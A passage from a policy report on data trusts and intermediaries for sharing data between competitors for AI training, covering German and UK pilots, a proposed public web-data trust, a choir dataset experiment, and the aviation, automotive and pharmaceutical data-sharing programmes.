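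Legal uncertainty slowed many projects too. In their interim report, *Wissenschaftliche Begleitung und Vernetzung der Projekte zur Entwicklung und praktischen Erprobung*, Kreutzer, Heimer and colleagues (2024) had already found that teams were unsure how to put legal requirements into practice and who would be liable. The final report distinguishes trade secrets from data protection and competition law. Trade secrets mostly concern the firms themselves, so the firms can settle the terms by contract and the steward can mediate. Public authorities enforce data protection and competition law, and private contracts don't bind them. The steward could promise to compensate A for a data protection fine, but A would still have to answer to the regulator.

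Official certification or an approved code of conduct could reduce that risk. Only one of the projects planned to develop such a scheme, which it designed for the trustee rather than the organisations supplying the data.

Checking users' identities and permissions caused a particularly large number of technical problems because no common standard works across platforms. In practice, systems often confirmed a user's identity and applied no further controls.

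### Mobility data and freight orders

TreuMoDa, which ran from January 2022 to December 2023, designed a trustee for data used in automated driving and tried out a prototype. The project used a test area for autonomous vehicles in the state of Baden-Württemberg. The partners were the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and two other research institutes.

Recordings of traffic can show faces and number plates. Kreutzer and colleagues report that the programme's transport projects had to adapt anonymisation to each use, and needed human checks as well as software. Blurring every face does no harm if the user wants to count cars, but it could ruin the data for a system that predicts from a pedestrian's gaze whether they are about to step into the road. No standard exists for anonymising traffic data, so Kreutzer and colleagues want a trusted body, such as a data trustee, to do the work and take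 responsibility for it.

This is a good argument for a steward with technical skill. But TreuMoDa had no carmaker among its partners, so while it could show how to prepare driving data for sharing, it could show much less about whether one carmaker would let another train on its data.

TRANSIT, a logistics project, did include a business, the courier company fox-COURIER, which worked with Leipzig University and an applied computing institute from January 2022 to June 2024. TRANSIT is probably the freight pilot described earlier, whose trustee wanted to know how busy each haulier was, because it was the only logistics project in the programme. The service that would use those figures was still only planned, so nobody has tested whether hauliers would give them to a trustee if no one else could see them.

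Secrecy might be enough for these hauliers, because they were worried about their customers and not about each other. It would not help a haulier afraid of losing work to rivals, since the trustee gives each order to only one haulier.

### Business secrets, neutrality and rivals

Companies were much less willing to share data than individuals or research institutes, according to the surveys and other literature that Kreutzer and colleagues reviewed. Companies expected little direct benefit and worried about security, leaked business secrets, breaking the law and damage to their reputation. Some also lacked the staff or skills. When the study mentions competitors, the concern is usually that they will see something sensitive, such as a secret in the data or the business idea behind a query, and a steward can do a good deal to reduce that risk. The companies' listed concerns did not include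 a rival gaining from a permitted use.

The competitive-advantage concern may be absent because of who took part. The consortia were mostly universities, research institutes and hospitals, with some associations and technology companies. None included two rival manufacturers, although firms outside a consortium may have supplied data. Many projects also used data that was not sensitive, and only about a fifth of the use cases needed special measures to limit what the data disclosed. A, B and C would be a harder case than most of these pilots.

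Interviewees' views on neutrality depended on the field. For health data, they preferred a public body, a research institute or a non-profit association. In other fields, they would accept a private company if its business model ruled out using the data against those who supplied or used it. They also wanted an operator that would still exist in ten or twenty years, which counted against start-ups. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that legal form and the profit motive matter less than structural protection against conflicts of interest.

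However, some of their advice could create such conflicts. They suggest that a new trustee use the reputation of a well-known company or association to gain credibility, and offer data suppliers and users seats on its supervisory board or part ownership. If A were the well-known company, B and C would probably trust the steward less. Equal seats for all three firms would be safer, though two could then outvote the third.

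The organisations most eager to run a data trustee were usually already active in the field and hoped to benefit from new uses of the data. This gave them a reason to do the job well, but it also meant they weren't strictly neutral.

Official recognition had not yet done much to build trust. By August 2025, shortly before registration under the Data Governance Act became compulsory for all such services, 24 had registered in the EU. None of the pilots had obtained a certificate based on existing standards. The plant-breeding project stressed that trust develops mainly between people, and that legal and organisational measures must support the technology.

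### How a steward can earn its income

A steward has to pay for staff, computers and legal advice even if it makes no profit. Charging for the data is the easiest way to cover these costs, but a steward that earns more when more people use the data has a reason to approve their requests. If it kept 10 per cent of licence fees, approving D's offer of €300,000 for the model would earn it €30,000, and A could no longer be sure that it had decided on the merits.

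It is also unclear what the data should cost. Kreutzer and colleagues describe three ways to set a price: the market price of similar data, the cost of collecting and processing the data, or its value to the user. Most kinds of data have no market price, and few pilots thought the first method suitable. Users often learn what data is worth only after using it, and they may keep that value secret. The pilots generally preferred to charge their costs plus a margin.

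The report advises trustees to choose a fee model that suits their field and, if necessary, test it before committing to it. The table sets out the main options and includes some objections that the report does not raise.

| Source of income | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per dataset, volume or transaction | Users pay for what they take; suits large, steady flows such as weather data | Rewards a profit-making trustee for spreading data more widely than necessary; hard to set when the value varies |
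| Subscription or membership | Steady income that does not rise with each use | Members pay before they know the value; each departure leaves a gap |
| Free exchange, paid analysis | Cheap to repeat once the trustee has built the service | The trustee gains a commercial interest in what it does with the data |
| Public money | Covers the start, when there are few users | Taxpayers bear the cost, and it may end |

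The pilots tended to favour subscriptions, sometimes with lower prices or free access for researchers and public bodies, but had trouble implementing them. One reason is that in a small group, each departure sharply raises the fees for those who remain. If a steward costs €200,000 a year and three firms, A, B and C, split the bill equally, each pays about €66,700. If C leaves, A and B must pay €100,000 each, and one of them may decide to leave as well. C could therefore put pressure on the steward by threatening to leave. A one-year notice period or a reserve fund would weaken that threat.

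Kreutzer and colleagues think paid analysis has the best commercial prospects, because a trustee can reuse its methods. The law is the main obstacle, and their report is not quite consistent about it. The chapter on law suggests a trustee selling only results may fall outside the Data Governance Act. However, the chapter on business models says legal uncertainty is greatest for these services. The reform now before the EU institutions would allow registered providers to sell analysis under certain conditions.

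If the steward sells analysis, participants also have to trust it despite a conflict of interest. A steward that sold breakdown forecasts to the whole industry would want as many customers as possible, including D. The firms could reduce this conflict by having the steward provide analysis only to members, at cost, but they would give up most of the extra income.

UK Biobank, a large health database, gives companies that pay for a new dataset, such as extra scans of its volunteers, exclusive access to it for nine months before opening it to all users. Rival companies that pool their data could do something similar. If one company paid to fit better sensors and shared the readings with the pool, it might get exclusive use of the improved model for nine months. This would reward the company for helping its competitors, though firms denied access during that period might object under competition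 law.

Kreutzer and colleagues cite literature that finds public money is often essential at the start, but they want governments to attach conditions to it, such as reusing existing software and publishing the results. They also think a few larger, longer projects with milestones would achieve more than many small ones, which amounts to a criticism of the programme they studied.

### Subsidies, volunteers and no comparison group

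Subsidies make it hard to tell whether anyone would pay for a trustee. A firm that joins a pilot at the ministry's expense has shown some curiosity, but it may not be willing to pay €66,700 a year. The limited number of projects that became permanent suggests that many firms would not.

The teams had also chosen to apply for money to build data trustees, so they presumably believed in the idea, and the results include little about companies that refused to get involved. The autumn 2024 survey on obstacles had only 12 responses. Seven of the 20 projects had already ended by then, and teams that had lost interest may have been less likely to reply.

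The programme also had no comparison group of similar organisations trying to share similar data without a steward, so it is impossible to tell from its results what a steward adds. If six out of ten groups succeeded with a steward and the same share succeeded with an ordinary contract, the steward would have made no difference to the success rate. Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. A project may have ended because nobody had a good use for the data, a problem no steward could have fixed.

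A later funding round could provide better evidence. The ministry could select 40 groups that want to share data, then randomly give half an independent steward and the other half a lawyer and a model contract worth the same amount. Two years after the funding ended, it could count how many groups in each half were still sharing data. Some of the groups should consist of direct competitors, as in the survey experiment suggested earlier.

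### The British pilots and an international survey

Britain tested data trusts earlier and on a smaller scale. In 2018 the ODI worked with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, to assess them, as Hall and Pesenti's review had recommended. Three pilots followed, covering data for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, data on food waste, and city data in the London borough of Greenwich. The results came out in 2019.

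The pilots examined whether a data trust would suit each problem and what it might look like. None set up a working trust, so the pilots provide evidence about interest and design, but not about how a steward behaves when participants disagree or whether firms stay once they have to pay.

The food pilot came closest to the manufacturers' situation, because figures on waste can reveal how much a company makes and sells. The wildlife pilot was more relevant to AI training, because pictures of animals and animal products can train software to recognise them. However, its contributors shared the aim of stopping smugglers and had little reason to fear competition from each other.

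The ODI concluded that data trusts could be a useful way to increase access to data while retaining trust, but presented them as one of several options. It decided that they "are not legal trusts", although the trustees accept some of the liability. It also published a description of a data trust's life cycle, with advice for people who want to fund one, explore the idea or request access to data.

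The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of governments founded in 2020, later surveyed 45 practitioners about what existing projects were doing, whatever the projects called themselves. These projects performed many, but not all, of a data trust's functions.

The small number of data trusts is therefore less discouraging than it looks, because organisations can get some of the benefits without setting up a full trust. Any competent contractor can check users, clean data and keep logs. A, B and C would also need someone who had the power to refuse a use that one of them wanted, and who owed the other two a duty they could enforce.

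## Data trusts proposed or tried for AI training

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or the UK, set up a public data trust to control commercial developers' access to text and images from the web.

The argument for a trust starts with bargaining power. One illustrator who withholds a few drawings does not noticeably affect a model, so a developer has no reason to negotiate. People who might have hired the illustrator can use an image generator instead, and chatbots that answer questions can reduce websites' traffic and advertising income. A trust that controlled everyone's contributions could demand something in return.

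Chan and colleagues proposed that a board representing many parts of society run the trust and report regularly to the legislature. They wanted the trust to be as independent as a central bank, and suggested that it keep part of its income so that the government could not control it through its budget. An English private trust needs identifiable beneficiaries, so a trust for the whole public would probably have to be a charity or have its own Act of Parliament.

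The trust would scrape the web itself, within copyright and privacy law, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If a site forbids scraping, its users could opt in. The trust would also seek the private user data that companies such as Google and Meta hold, and the ratings and sample answers that paid workers produce for fine-tuning models. It would clean and document the data, then license it to commercial developers for a share of the revenue from their models.

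Chan and colleagues did not set a rate for developers' payments to the trust. At 1 per cent, a developer earning $10 billion a year would pay $100 million. The money could fund grants to artists, much as Canada gives artists the proceeds of a levy on cassette and CD sales. The trust could also require developers to accept audits, or to limit how fast customers can query a model, which would make it harder to flood the web with poor material.

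### How the trust would check a model's training data

A developer that signed up would promise to train only on the trust's data. Chan and colleagues suggested three checks.

The trust could hide "digital signatures" in the data, for example by putting the same secret code after every use of an odd phrase. A model trained on the data should complete the phrase with the code, which other models would almost never do. Chan and colleagues cite research in which altering 0.01 per cent of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. But the signatures would also appear in a model trained on both the trust's data and the developer's own scraped data. Some training methods also weaken signatures, and it is unclear whether any signature can be at once hard to find, easy for the model to learn and harmless to its performance.

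The trust could use a method called proof of learning to detect whether the developer trained on other data. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the result nearly matches the developer's next saved copy. It also checks that the first copy has random weights, because the developer could otherwise have started from a model already trained on other data.

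Repeating every interval would cost as much as the original training, so the trust has to take a sample. If it picks intervals at random, then roughly

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)^m

Here s is the share of intervals in which the developer used outside data, and m is the number of intervals the trust checks. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer cheated in 10. Checking 50 gives the trust about a 40 per cent chance of catching the developer. Checking 300 raises the chance to over 95 per cent, but if the original training cost $500 million, the checks would cost about $150 million, more than a year's royalties in the earlier example. The trust could save money by checking the intervals in which the model changed most, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of choosing intervals has a formal guarantee.

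Finally, the trust has to make sure that the developer releases the same model the trust checked. Before running a model, a cloud provider could compare its hash with that of the checked model. If the developer uses its own computers, the trust could put unusual questions to both the released model and the checked one and compare the answers, but only if it has a copy of the checked model. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if only the developer has the final weights.

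### Developers can scrape for themselves

These checks are useless against a developer that never signs up, which is the weakest part of the proposal. Chan and colleagues thought a complete ban on scraping was infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists rely on it, so they looked for other ways to get developers to sign up.

A law could require companies to get the trust's permission before training commercial models on scraped data. This would probably be the most effective option, but it needs strong political support, and the trust would still have to find out what data developers outside the scheme had used. A voluntary certificate, similar to a Fair Trade label, would be easier to introduce, but it would work only if enough customers cared where a chatbot's training data came from to make up for the cost of royalties and checks.

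The trust would also save developers the work of collecting and cleaning data, and might reduce their legal risk. Most web pages carry no licence, so their authors reserve all rights by default. If the law empowered the trust to license those pages, the trust could sell developers permission they cannot get by scraping.

The value of that permission depends on copyright law, which has become more contested since 2023. The OECD post reports over 50 copyright and data protection lawsuits worldwide, and more websites using technical barriers and contract terms to stop scrapers. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, on the evidence before them, that training language models on books was fair use, a defence under US copyright law. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge held that fair use did not cover a permanent library of pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.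 In *Kadrey v Meta*, the judge thought authors with better evidence of harm to their market could often win.

An American developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to give a trust a permanent share of its revenue. After the *Bartz* ruling, buying one copy of each book might be cheaper. A licence should be worth more in the EU, where copyright owners can opt out of commercial AI training. But owners with valuable archives can sell access themselves, as News Corp and Reddit did with OpenAI in 2024, so they would gain less from joining a trust.

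Collecting societies, which license music and other works for many authors at once, already do part of the trust's job. According to AlphaGalileo's *Threat or opportunity?*, the umbrella body for these societies in Europe says that AI companies systematically refused its members' requests for licensing agreements. Apart from some deals between major record labels and AI companies in the US, it knows of no agreements that cover training on authors' works in Europe. This is one side's account, but it suggests that pooling rights gives authors little leverage while developers believe they can use the works without a license.

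Control of web data may also give a trust less power now than it would have in 2023. Chan and colleagues warned that model-generated training data could weaken the trust's position, so they advised setting it up early. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, argues that access to proprietary data gives developers an enormous market advantage. A trust that controlled only public web data would not control that proprietary data. For data that holders cannot publish openly, Tarkowski recommends a wider range of arrangements, including data trusts and cooperatives.

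Most of the people whose work the public trust would collect do not compete meaningfully with AI developers' other suppliers, and their work is already online. Competition would become a problem with the private user data, because if Google's data went into the trust, Meta could apply to train on it. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could choose to transfer their data or that the government could order the companies to hand it over. They also expect crowdsourcing platforms to hesitate for competitive reasons, and suggest a government mandate for them too. A mandate may overcome a company's refusal without reducing its fear of helping rivals.

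### The choral data trust experiment

The Art Newspaper (2024) reported in March that Serpentine, a public art gallery in London, would test a data trust with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, using recordings of British choirs.

According to Serpentine's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2025), 15 choirs recorded songs and vocal exercises by Herndon and Dryhurst that June. At each session, eight soloists with their own microphones stood inside a circle formed by the rest of the choir. The two artists used the resulting dataset of 483 recordings to train models with researchers from IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers from the AI company Stability AI.

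In *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) describe how the choirs took part in decisions about the data. Serpentine set up a "trusted data intermediary", a team of its own curators, legal experts and an independent data steward. The steward, Jennifer Ding, was the choirs' main contact. The intermediary's contracts run through a company named as Serpentine LLC in the paper and as SG Commerce Limited in Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset (uk-choral-ai)*. Serpentine had also commissioned the artwork, so the intermediary as a whole was not neutral. Ding is the paper's lead author, and all her co-authors worked on the experiment.

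Ding held online meetings to explain the training, and the team then ran a survey that drew more than 100 responses. Only 4 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on the recordings, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with other people doing so. While 92 per cent wanted credit for their choir, only 34 per cent wanted it for themselves. Some singers found it dehumanising to hear their performances called "data".

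The team then used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements, to find out what licence the singers wanted. The 37 participants cast over 700 votes and fell into three groups, one fairly relaxed about reuse and two opposed to public release and commercial use. Even so, 90 per cent of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who kept to the licence. About 80 per cent supported non-commercial use if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. The choirs together have hundreds of members, so these 37 may not have been typical.

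Performers have legal rights over recordings of their performances. The singers' agreement with the intermediary pools these rights and sets terms for later use. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, can also authorise the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. The arrangement resembles the bottom-up trust that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, and Delacroix's research centre was a partner in the project. But it rests on contracts and mandates, and the title of Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) has "trust" in quotation marks.

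The licence that Serpentine (2025) issued for the dataset largely matches the vote. It allows non-commercial art, research, teaching and private use. Users may not share the recordings or extract the soloists' voices. They must publish any model on terms that require credit, rule out commercial use and apply equally to later versions. Commercial users must ask Serpentine, which can refuse or set conditions. The licence gives the choirs no vote on these requests, though their own agreement with the intermediary also sets terms for later use.

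Two clauses limit the protection. Users must delete the recordings when the licence ends, but not the models trained on them. The licence also does not restrict anything that the law would allow without permission. If Parliament created a broad copyright exception for AI training, developers who obtained the recordings could rely on it to avoid much of the licence.

The models were part of Herndon and Dryhurst's exhibition, *The Call*, from autumn 2024 until early 2025. Serpentine reported afterwards that the models and the dataset were available. It directs readers to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, for the dataset, but does not say where to find the models. The Serpentine dataset card offers only a compressed preview of about 6 gigabytes. It lists two complete versions, the larger of which is 240 gigabytes, but marks both as unavailable. The card shows 21 downloads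 in a month. According to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*, the public could add their voices at a final session just before the exhibition closed, for use "as the project evolves".

The singers in this experiment had more say than contributors to singing datasets usually do. *Revising research practices for singing data collection* finds that contributors have very little authority over who gets access, even though new AI capabilities can expose them to harm long after the recording. The experiment produced a workable licence based on contributors' views, but there is little evidence yet of how the intermediary would handle a breach or a lucrative commercial offer.

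The choir example also provides almost no evidence about the competitive-advantage concern, because the Carnoustie Choir loses nothing if a model learns from the Leeds singers too. These singers worried about use by outsiders, which a steward can help prevent by refusing access.

### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, leaves such decisions to the contributors. According to *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026), the idea grew partly out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project to which more than half a million people have contributed speech data in hundreds of languages. As generative AI spread, some contributing communities began to ask who benefited when AI companies used their open datasets. Some still wanted full openness, while others wanted more control or payment.

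Contributors to the Collective can publish their data openly, limit it to research and education, restrict it to certain regions, charge for it or ask for credit. For instance, a group that speaks a minority language could let universities use its recordings for free and require companies to pay.

Like a data trust, the Collective has a clear purpose, licences that set conditions on use, and a way for contributors to share in the benefits. But it lacks a trust's central feature, a steward who makes decisions on the contributors' behalf. Gillin reports that the people who create the data make those decisions, not the platform. A duty of loyalty or impartiality matters most when someone has discretion, and the platform has little. The Collective is therefore closer to a data marketplace with unusually flexible licences.

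This gives contributors the sense of control that Abbas and colleagues linked to willingness to share. But each group has to decide its own terms, and the groups do not bargain together. If two groups hold similar recordings of the same language and one charges $10,000 while the other charges nothing, most developers will take the free set. A steward acting for both could negotiate a single price, although if the groups were businesses, that could breach competition law.

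The two groups in this example compete to supply data. Neither sells products that a rival could improve by training on its recordings, so neither has the manufacturers' reason to withhold data. The Collective may show what terms communities want, but it is a poor test of whether a steward can reassure competing firms.

### Data holders and AI developers

Businesses that hold data often have more at stake. The study behind the OECD post examined what hinders sharing between data holders and AI developers. It treats sharing as a transaction and compares data with goods such as crude oil or treasury bonds, which have standards and institutions that support trade. Data has no common standard because different kinds fall under different laws and carry different risks.

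The study sorts data into five groups under EU law: copyrighted content, personal data, trade secrets, public-sector data and open data. One dataset can fall into several groups. For example, A's failure records could count as both trade secrets and personal data, so the steward would have to satisfy two sets of rules.

The study also considers what buyers need. A developer that can't confirm a dataset is lawful and accurate risks being sued or training a faulty model. Smaller organisations often lack the expertise to exchange large volumes of data. A competent steward could help with both problems by checking data for buyers and doing the technical work for small suppliers. The post concentrates on other tools, such as opt-outs, smart contracts and ways of tracing how much particular data contributed to a model.

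AI developers are mostly customers of data holders, but the two can also compete. A newspaper that licenses its archive may lose readers to a chatbot that uses the archive to answer their questions. The OECD post does not report separate results for such cases, so it offers no evidence on whether an intermediary makes competitors more willing to share data.

### A data commons for small manufacturers

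Only one of these projects is designed for firms like A, B and C. *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)*, by Sweeney, Barker and Shank, proposes a system in which small manufacturers pool data with suppliers, researchers and "even competitors". About 74 per cent of American manufacturing firms have fewer than 20 employees, and few of them have enough data or expertise to develop AI tools alone. The proposed uses include predictive maintenance.

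Manufacturers would first describe a problem and contribute data. Researchers would develop a solution, and a commercial provider would turn it into a reliable product and train the manufacturers to use it. The firms would control and combine their data through MyDataCan, an existing privacy system, without exposing their raw records to one another.

Many of the German pilots were held back because they had no clear use, and starting with a problem avoids this. Including a commercial provider also helps, because a firm with 15 employees is unlikely to maintain its own model. However, Sweeney and colleagues base the main benefits they claim on applying their design, on paper, to existing types of data commons. They do not show that manufacturers shared more data because of the design.

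In one of their examples, about 70 universities that compete for staff and students share figures on salaries, tuition fees and enrolment through the Association of American Universities Data Exchange. A similar group of almost 200 colleges and universities gives its reports only to members that contribute data. The manufacturers could copy that rule to keep out firms that want the model without sharing any records. Copying what the universities share would be riskier, because exchanging prices could break competition law.

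Sweeney and colleagues recognise that firms fear losing their competitive edge, but their main answer is to keep sensitive data private, which leaves B free to benefit from the finished tool. The commercial provider would also have a reason to sell the tool to D and other firms that had contributed nothing, and the design includes no independent steward to decide whether the provider may do so.

The proposal would be easier to try with manufacturers that use the same machines but sell different things. A maker of bicycle parts and a maker of pump housings could both benefit from a model that predicts spindle failures, and neither would lose orders to the other. Based on Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, competing firms might still join if their main rival were a much larger company with plenty of its own data.

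## The record of intermediaries between competitors

Since 2007, competing American airlines have given records of their mistakes to the same outside organisation, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE also handles data for a partnership of rival carmakers. Neither programme was created to train commercial models, and the companies in both share an interest in safety.

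### Airlines' safety records

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) with the industry in October 2007. Airlines contribute confidential data, mainly flight recorder readings and reports in which pilots and other staff describe safety problems, including their own errors.

*FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how airlines remove details that identify the company and crew from their data before sending it to MITRE under a signed agreement. MITRE combines it with government data. Each airline can then compare its own figures with the average for similar airlines. An airline might learn, for example, that its pilots land too fast on 3 flights in 100 when the average is 2, but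 not which of its rivals do better.

According to ASIAS, contributors own their data, and no other participant can access it directly. MITRE must have no commercial interest in the data. Participants may use ASIAS information only to find and reduce safety problems across the whole system, and never to punish anyone. An executive board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each study. ASIAS differs from a data trust as the ODI defined it, because MITRE looks after the data but the participants' board decides how to use it.

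Membership has grown to include nearly all the large US airlines. According to ASIAS's own history, seven airlines signed up in 2007, but according to the 2013 audit there were 11 original members. By 2013 there were 44 members. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) counted 41 airlines, which the FAA estimated accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 smaller operators, and a few manufacturers, universities and others.

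Members do not always contribute all their data. In 2013 only 24 of the 44 airlines supplied flight-recorder data, though 12 more were preparing to. One airline captured just 60 to 75 per cent of its recordings each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download them. In rare cases, an airline ran a reporting programme for its mechanics, dispatchers or cabin crew but did not share the results.

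The promise not to punish anyone probably mattered more to the airlines than protection from each other. Pilots would have little reason to report their own mistakes if the FAA could use the reports against them. None of ASIAS's six guiding principles mentions competitors. Airlines also lose little when a rival becomes safer, since a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. By contrast, a manufacturer may lose an order to a rival that has fewer breakdowns.

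### Keeping the regulator out

To keep the airlines' trust, the FAA limited what its own staff could see. In 2013 it had about 70 accounts with access to confidential ASIAS data, mostly for people on its safety teams and boards. The inspectors who supervise airlines generally did not have accounts.

This also kept national safety trends from FAA inspectors. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts at 26 FAA offices. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 74 per cent thought that seeing these trends would improve their supervision of airlines. They wanted industry-wide trends, not individual airlines' records. The FAA had promised to share them by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors still could not see the trends.

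ASIAS also limits what accident investigators can see. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, describes its 2012 agreement with ASIAS. The NTSB can request information only about specific accidents involving US airlines. The ASIAS board must approve each request and review anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data.

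On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. During the NTSB's investigation, ASIAS supplied figures on earlier close encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

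ASIAS had access to radar-based data on close encounters before the crash, but its staff did not actively monitor it. The airline, PSA, was a member of ASIAS but could not see that data, and its own records took three to six months to appear in the system. The Army was not a member. The NTSB concluded that limited access to such data, and limited use of it, had made the danger harder to spot.

The radar data came from the FAA, so secrecy between airlines was not the main problem. The FAA also had several other sources that pointed to the risk, and it had rejected air traffic controllers' proposals to move the helicopter route. But the case shows that a trusted intermediary can hold data that no one acts on. A, B and C could face a smaller version of this problem if their steward noticed a dangerous fault while cleaning the records. Their contract should let the steward warn all three firms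 at once, without waiting for one of them to ask about the fault.

### What ASIAS has achieved

ASIAS's clearest results are specific changes to how planes fly. Its first study, of unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California, led to measures to reduce them elsewhere. In Denver, its analysis helped the FAA and airlines design a new approach path, angled three degrees away from a neighbouring runway, to reduce collision warnings. They adopted it in 2022 after about a decade of work on the problem.

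It is much harder to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. Between 2007 and 2013 the industry and government's joint safety team identified 76 safety measures, and only five of them came from confidential ASIAS data. Airlines had also improved safety a great deal without it. According to ASIAS, the same team had reported an 83 per cent fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents by autumn 2007, when ASIAS was just starting.

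ASIAS has only recently begun to invite outsiders to build AI models with its data. In 2026 it opened a competition for teams of universities and ASIAS members, who will work in a controlled computer environment and present their results in 2027. The contacts for the competition work at Delta and United, two direct competitors. According to ASIAS, the teams can use proprietary data only from contributors that have explicitly agreed to this use. Although contributors have shared data for safety studies for nearly twenty years, ASIAS does not have general permission to let others train models on it. A, B and C should expect the same caution if their steward later proposes a model for something other than breakdowns.

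### Carmakers and driver assistance

In 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, adapted ASIAS for the car industry as the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Six carmakers took part in the first phase, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)* (2020). There were eight by January 2021, according to MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America’s Roads Expands* (2021). MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) lists 11, including Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai and Toyota. Together, the 11 make nearly 80 per cent of the cars and light commercial vehicles sold in the US.

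The carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each vehicle has. NHTSA supplies police crash reports. MITRE links the two and works out whether cars with a feature such as automatic emergency braking crash less often. All members get the combined results, and each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average. The government sees only the combined results.

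NHTSA's web page *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* sets out how the programme's members make decisions. Each member, including NHTSA, has one vote, and they act only if all agree. A carmaker can leave at any time. Joining is free because the US transport department pays the whole cost. The page does not include a rule like ASIAS's ban on punitive use, but NHTSA would find it hard to act against a carmaker whose individual results it cannot see.

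The second study, which MITRE completed in January 2025, covered nine carmakers, 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49 per cent. The reduction rose from 46 per cent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 per cent in model years 2021 to 2023. Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 9 per cent.

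These figures measure the effect of the brakes, not of PARTS, since carmakers had already developed and installed the technology. PARTS added a large and credible measurement, which no carmaker could have made alone for the whole market. The measurement may have helped carmakers decide which systems to improve, but there is no estimate of how many crashes that prevented.

MITRE's *Merging Auto Technologies with Crash Data Saves Lives on U.S. Roads* (2025) says members know that the data is "never used for competitive advantage". MITRE can keep Ford from seeing Toyota's data, but it can't fully prevent members from gaining a competitive advantage once it shares the results. A carmaker that learns its brakes are worse than average and improves them will have a better car to sell, and helping carmakers make such improvements is one of the programme's aims.

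The carmakers probably accept this for two reasons. A weak performer learns from the private comparison that it is behind, but not how the leaders got ahead. The data is also fairly harmless, because a rival can find out what features a car has by buying one. PARTS members are now exploring how to use data from sensors inside the vehicles, which could reveal much more about how each company's system works. If all 11 agree to share that data, it will be a better test of whether an intermediary can reassure rivals.

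Tesla, which collects large amounts of driving data from its own cars, is not among the 11. Its absence would fit Tsoy and Konstantinov's prediction that a firm with far more data than its rivals will refuse to pool it. But Tesla could have other reasons for staying out, and several carmakers with no obvious lead in data are also missing.

### How much credit belongs to MITRE

Some participants do credit the intermediary. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), published in Business Aviation Insider by an association of business aircraft operators, describes MITRE as a trusted third party because of its unusual position as a non-profit that works for the government. In a 2015 Flight Safety Foundation article, people who recruited business operators to ASIAS said the operators were willing to join because of work on sharing flight data some 15 years earlier. The article also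 mentions minimal cost and tight security.

Membership figures cannot separate these influences. MITRE ran PARTS both when it had six carmakers and when it had 11. Its independence may have been necessary for the later members to join, but something else must have changed their minds, perhaps the results of the first study. Both programmes also began with public money, a regulator's backing and a common interest in safety. A steward for A, B and C might have none of these, and would then have to ask each firm to pay a share of the steward's costs.

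### Drug companies that trained models together

Ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, went further than the airlines and carmakers by training models for their own commercial research. Their project, MELLODDY, ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from the EU and the industry.

To find a new drug, a company tests huge numbers of molecules in the laboratory, for example to see which ones block a protein involved in a disease. A model trained on past tests can predict which new molecules are worth making. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) explains that the companies treat their test results as trade secrets, because patents do not yet protect most of them. None would share its data with another, but they were interested in sharing models trained on everyone's data, as long as nobody could see or infer the data.

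MELLODDY used a form of federated learning in which the companies shared only part of each model:

1. The shared part of the model turns a description of a molecule into a list of numbers that is useful for predicting many different tests.
2. A private part turns those numbers into predictions for one company's own tests.
3. Each company trains both parts on its own data, then sends a masked update of the shared part only.
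4. The system combines the ten updates and returns the improved shared part to all the companies.

Each company therefore ended up with a different model. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) describes the partners as building models for their own private tests on top of a shared representation. Bayer could benefit from the shared part's training on Novartis's molecules without finding out which proteins Novartis was studying.

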